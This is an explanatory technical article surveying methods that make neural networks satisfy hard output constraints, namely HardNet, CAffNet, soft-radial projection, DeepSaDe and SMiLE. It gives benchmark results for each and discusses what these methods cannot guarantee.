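In a larger test, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1,182 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for HardNet. HardNet took 22 minutes to train, compared with 78 seconds for a plain network.

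### More constraints than outputs

HardNet's formula can fail when there are more constraints than outputs. For example, AAᵀ has no inverse when the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. A more general version of A⁺ still exists, but it changes the proposal (2, 1) to (0.67, 0.67), whose sum of 1.33 exceeds the limit of 1.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this restriction. Their layer accepts any number of linear constraints, provided that at least one output satisfies them all:

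1. Take every subset of the constraints that is no larger than the number of outputs.
2. For each subset, treat its constraints as equations and find the nearest point to the proposal that solves them.
3. Discard every point that violates any of the original constraints.
4. Return the remaining point that is closest to the proposal.

The example has six subsets. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain, and the layer returns (1, 0) because it is closer to (2, 1). If a subset has many solutions, a second trainable network can move the point among them.

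If this shift is 0, the nearest allowed output is always one of the candidates. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set, so the correction cannot take the output further from a target that obeys the constraints. The correction therefore preserves universal approximation.

The number of subsets can grow exponentially. Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on a small version of the optimisation task with 5 outputs, 5 inequalities and 3 equations. Counting each equation as two inequalities gives 1,023 subsets. A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, uses only the single constraints and the largest subsets, 473 in all. For Min and Azizan's task with 100 variables, CAffNet would have about 10⁴⁵ subsets and CAffNet-Lite about 10⁴⁰.

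| Method | Objective | Largest violation of an equation | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0 | 25.7 s |
| Plain network with a penalty | −0.176 | 0.027 | 0.001 s |
| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 0.014 | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0 | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | −0.343 | 0 | 0.71 s |
| CAffNet with a transformer | −0.158 | 0 | 1.30 s |

HardNet violated nearly all the equations, but the task has eight constraints for five outputs, more than HardNet was designed for. CAffNet satisfied every constraint but took over 700 times as long. The transformer version also satisfied them all but found worse solutions than the plain network.

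In another test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. CAffNet's average cost was 862,000 and HardNet's was 451,000, but HardNet's lower cost is not a fair benchmark because it violated 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. When Zhao and colleagues added CAffNet's correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. They also warn that CAffNet's output can jump when two candidates are equally close to the proposal. Satisfying a constraint at every input doesn't limit how steeply the output changes between inputs.

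### Keeping a gradient outside the allowed set

Moving a proposal to the boundary can slow training. If the rule is y ≤ 1, the proposals 2 and 5 both become 1. A small change to either proposal leaves the output unchanged, so the output's gradient with respect to the proposal is zero.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by mapping different proposals to different outputs. They choose an anchor c strictly inside the allowed set and draw a ray from c through u. Let q be u itself if u is allowed, and otherwise the point where the ray leaves the set. The layer returns

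y = c + r · (q − c)

where r rises towards 1 as u moves away from c, but never reaches it. With c = 0 and r = 0.5 + 0.5u²/(u² + 1), the proposals 2 and 5 become 0.90 and 0.98. The allowed proposal 0.5 becomes 0.3, so engineers can't simply attach this layer to a network that is already trained.

The method works for any closed convex set with a nonempty interior, including sets with curved boundaries. The layer computes q with a formula when the constraints are linear, and finds it by searching along the ray for other convex sets. The network can still approximate any continuous target function that satisfies the constraint, because the layer is a continuous one-to-one map from all proposals onto the interior of the set, with a continuous inverse. If the target touches the boundary, it can first be moved slightly inwards. Applying the inverse to the target then gives a continuous function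 that an ordinary network can approximate.

Schneider and Kuhn trained networks to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. They measured the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Time per prediction run |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed point | 0.44 | 5.81 ms |
| HardNet, adapted to this set | 0.46 | 6.87 ms |
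| RAYEN, which stops at the boundary along a ray | 0.60 | 0.68 ms |
| Soft-radial projection | 0.70 | 0.76 ms |

On a second task, distributing ride-sharing vehicles over 150 zones, soft-radial projection, HardNet and RAYEN all served 84% of demand, while the nearest-point layer served 72%. Soft-radial projection's advantage over RAYEN therefore depends on the task. The method satisfies the constraints by construction, but when the best decision lies on the boundary, it can only approach that decision, not reach it. If the allowed set changes shape with the input, the layer may also need a new anchor for each input.

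### What a correction at one input cannot enforce

A layer that corrects the output at x has no access to the output at any other input, so by itself it cannot enforce a pairwise property such as monotonicity. For example, if a network returns 0.8 at x = 0.4 and 0.2 at x = 0.6, both outputs satisfy a rule that values lie between 0 and 1, but together they violate a rule that the output never decreases as x increases.

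Tighter limits don't solve this. To force every permitted function to be monotonic, the upper limit at each input must not exceed the lower limit at any larger input. If both limits vary continuously, they must then be equal everywhere, which leaves only one possible function.

Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) partly avoid this problem in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*. An observer estimates a system's hidden state from measurements, and they wanted any two estimates to converge when the measurements agree. They apply the linear correction to a network that receives both estimates, then train an ordinary network that receives one estimate to match it. The guarantee holds exactly for the two-input network. For the observer, it holds only to within an error that depends on the largest mismatch between the two networks anywhere in the domain, and training on samples does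 not bound that mismatch.

Engineers also need to know which outputs are allowed at every input. The rule "stop if a pedestrian is ahead" is easy to enforce if one input feature indicates whether a pedestrian is there, but not if the input is a camera image. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) points out that recognising the pedestrian is itself a prediction task.

The set of allowed outputs must also be nonempty. If one obstacle requires a left turn and another requires a right turn, no correction can satisfy both rules.

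All three layers also require the set of allowed outputs to be convex. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than at least one of four alternatives, no matter which, so its set of allowed outputs is non-convex. An engineer could require a lower score than one particular alternative, but that is stricter than Property 2.

### Letting a solver choose the last layer

DeepSaDe can handle "or". It enforces constraints of the form "for all x in a box, if P(x) then C(f(x))" by choosing suitable weights for the last layer, so the finished network needs no correction. Any inputs that P mentions go directly to the last layer as well as through the earlier ones. Each training step works as follows:

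1. Compute interval bounds on the values that enter the last layer, starting from the limits of the input domain.
2. Find last-layer weights that satisfy the constraint for every combination of values within these bounds. Try a few points along the gradient step first. If none works, a constraint solver searches for weights that also fit as many training examples as possible.
3. Save the network if it is the best so far on validation data.
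4. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent. This can break the guarantee, so the next step starts again with new bounds.

The intervals may include combinations that no input produces, so the method can enforce more than the constraint requires.

Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with networks trained using a penalty for constraint violations. The household-expenses task required total spending not to exceed income. The loan task required the network to refuse loans to applicants with a low income and no credit history. The music task required the network to label every Beatles song as rock or pop.

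| | Household expenses | Loans | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty: predictions that satisfy the constraint | 93.5% | 100% | 99.97% |
| Penalty: data points with a counterexample within 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% | 42% |
| Penalty: performance | error 30.5 | 80.2% correct | 82.5% correct |
| DeepSaDe: performance | error 38.4 | 80.0% correct | 80.1% correct |
| Training time, penalty | 4 minutes | 45 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
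| Training time, DeepSaDe | 28 hours | 7 minutes | 1.8 hours |

DeepSaDe had no violations in any of these tests, while the penalty left counterexamples near some data points in all three.

The guarantee can reduce accuracy and slow training. On sequences of four handwritten digits whose labels had to add up to more than 10, DeepSaDe labelled 6.6% of the sequences entirely correctly, compared with 23.9% for an unconstrained network. It took 63 hours to train, compared with 54 minutes for the unconstrained network. DeepSaDe handles only constraints on one input at a time.

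### Simple bounds around a complex network

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extends an earlier method to pairwise properties. It splits the network into a complex backbone, which computes a hidden vector z, and a linear output layer. Two simple trainable models compute a lower and an upper limit for each entry of z, and the network clips z to these limits before passing it to the output layer.

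A solver can then ignore the backbone. It searches for two inputs, each paired with a hidden vector from its box, whose outputs violate the property. If no such combination exists, the property holds over the whole domain, whatever the backbone computes. The check is sound but incomplete. As Francobaldi (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *SMILE*, a violation may involve a hidden vector that the backbone never produces, and removing such a violation restricts the network unnecessarily.

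Training has three phases. The first fits the data and keeps the limits in the right order. The second penalizes counterexamples that the solver finds and raises the penalty's weight while violations remain. The third adjusts only the simple models and the output layer until the solver proves that no counterexample exists. If this fails, the solver still gives an upper bound on the worst violation.

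Every network that Francobaldi and colleagues report reached zero violations, on three kinds of property:

- For monotonicity, they used nine functions of the form x + α·sin(ωx), eight of which fall in places.
- For individual fairness, they limited how much a prediction could change when only a person's recorded race changed. On three datasets about recidivism, law school admission and crime rates, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, a method designed for fairness, at similar or lower levels of variation.
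- For global robustness, they trained networks to recognise the digit zero. Changing each pixel by up to δ could change the score by at most ε, so a score above ε or below −ε guaranteed a stable label.

The robustness comparison used CROWN-IBP, which trains with certified bounds around each training image and computes new bounds for each test image.

| | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, δ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 98.8% |
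| Certified accuracy, δ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Clean accuracy, δ = 0.1 | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| Certified accuracy, δ = 0.1 | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| Training time | 3.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Time to label and certify 1,000 images | 11.2 s | 0.03 s |

SMiLE's certified accuracy at δ = 0.1 is barely higher than that of a network that always answers "not zero". Such a network would be perfectly robust, and it would be about 90% accurate because about nine in ten MNIST digits are not zeros.

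The solver's check also leaves the backbone little influence. The solver chooses the two hidden vectors separately, even when the two inputs are identical, so a monotonicity check could compare the highest output in a box with the lowest output in the same box. The proof succeeds only if these two outputs are equal within numerical tolerance, so the simple models alone determine the final function.

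For robustness and fairness, the same argument shows that the backbone can change the output by at most ε. The simple models in the digit test were linear. When the score is far enough from 0 to certify the label, the linear model's output has the same sign as the score, so a linear classifier would have given the same label to every certified input.
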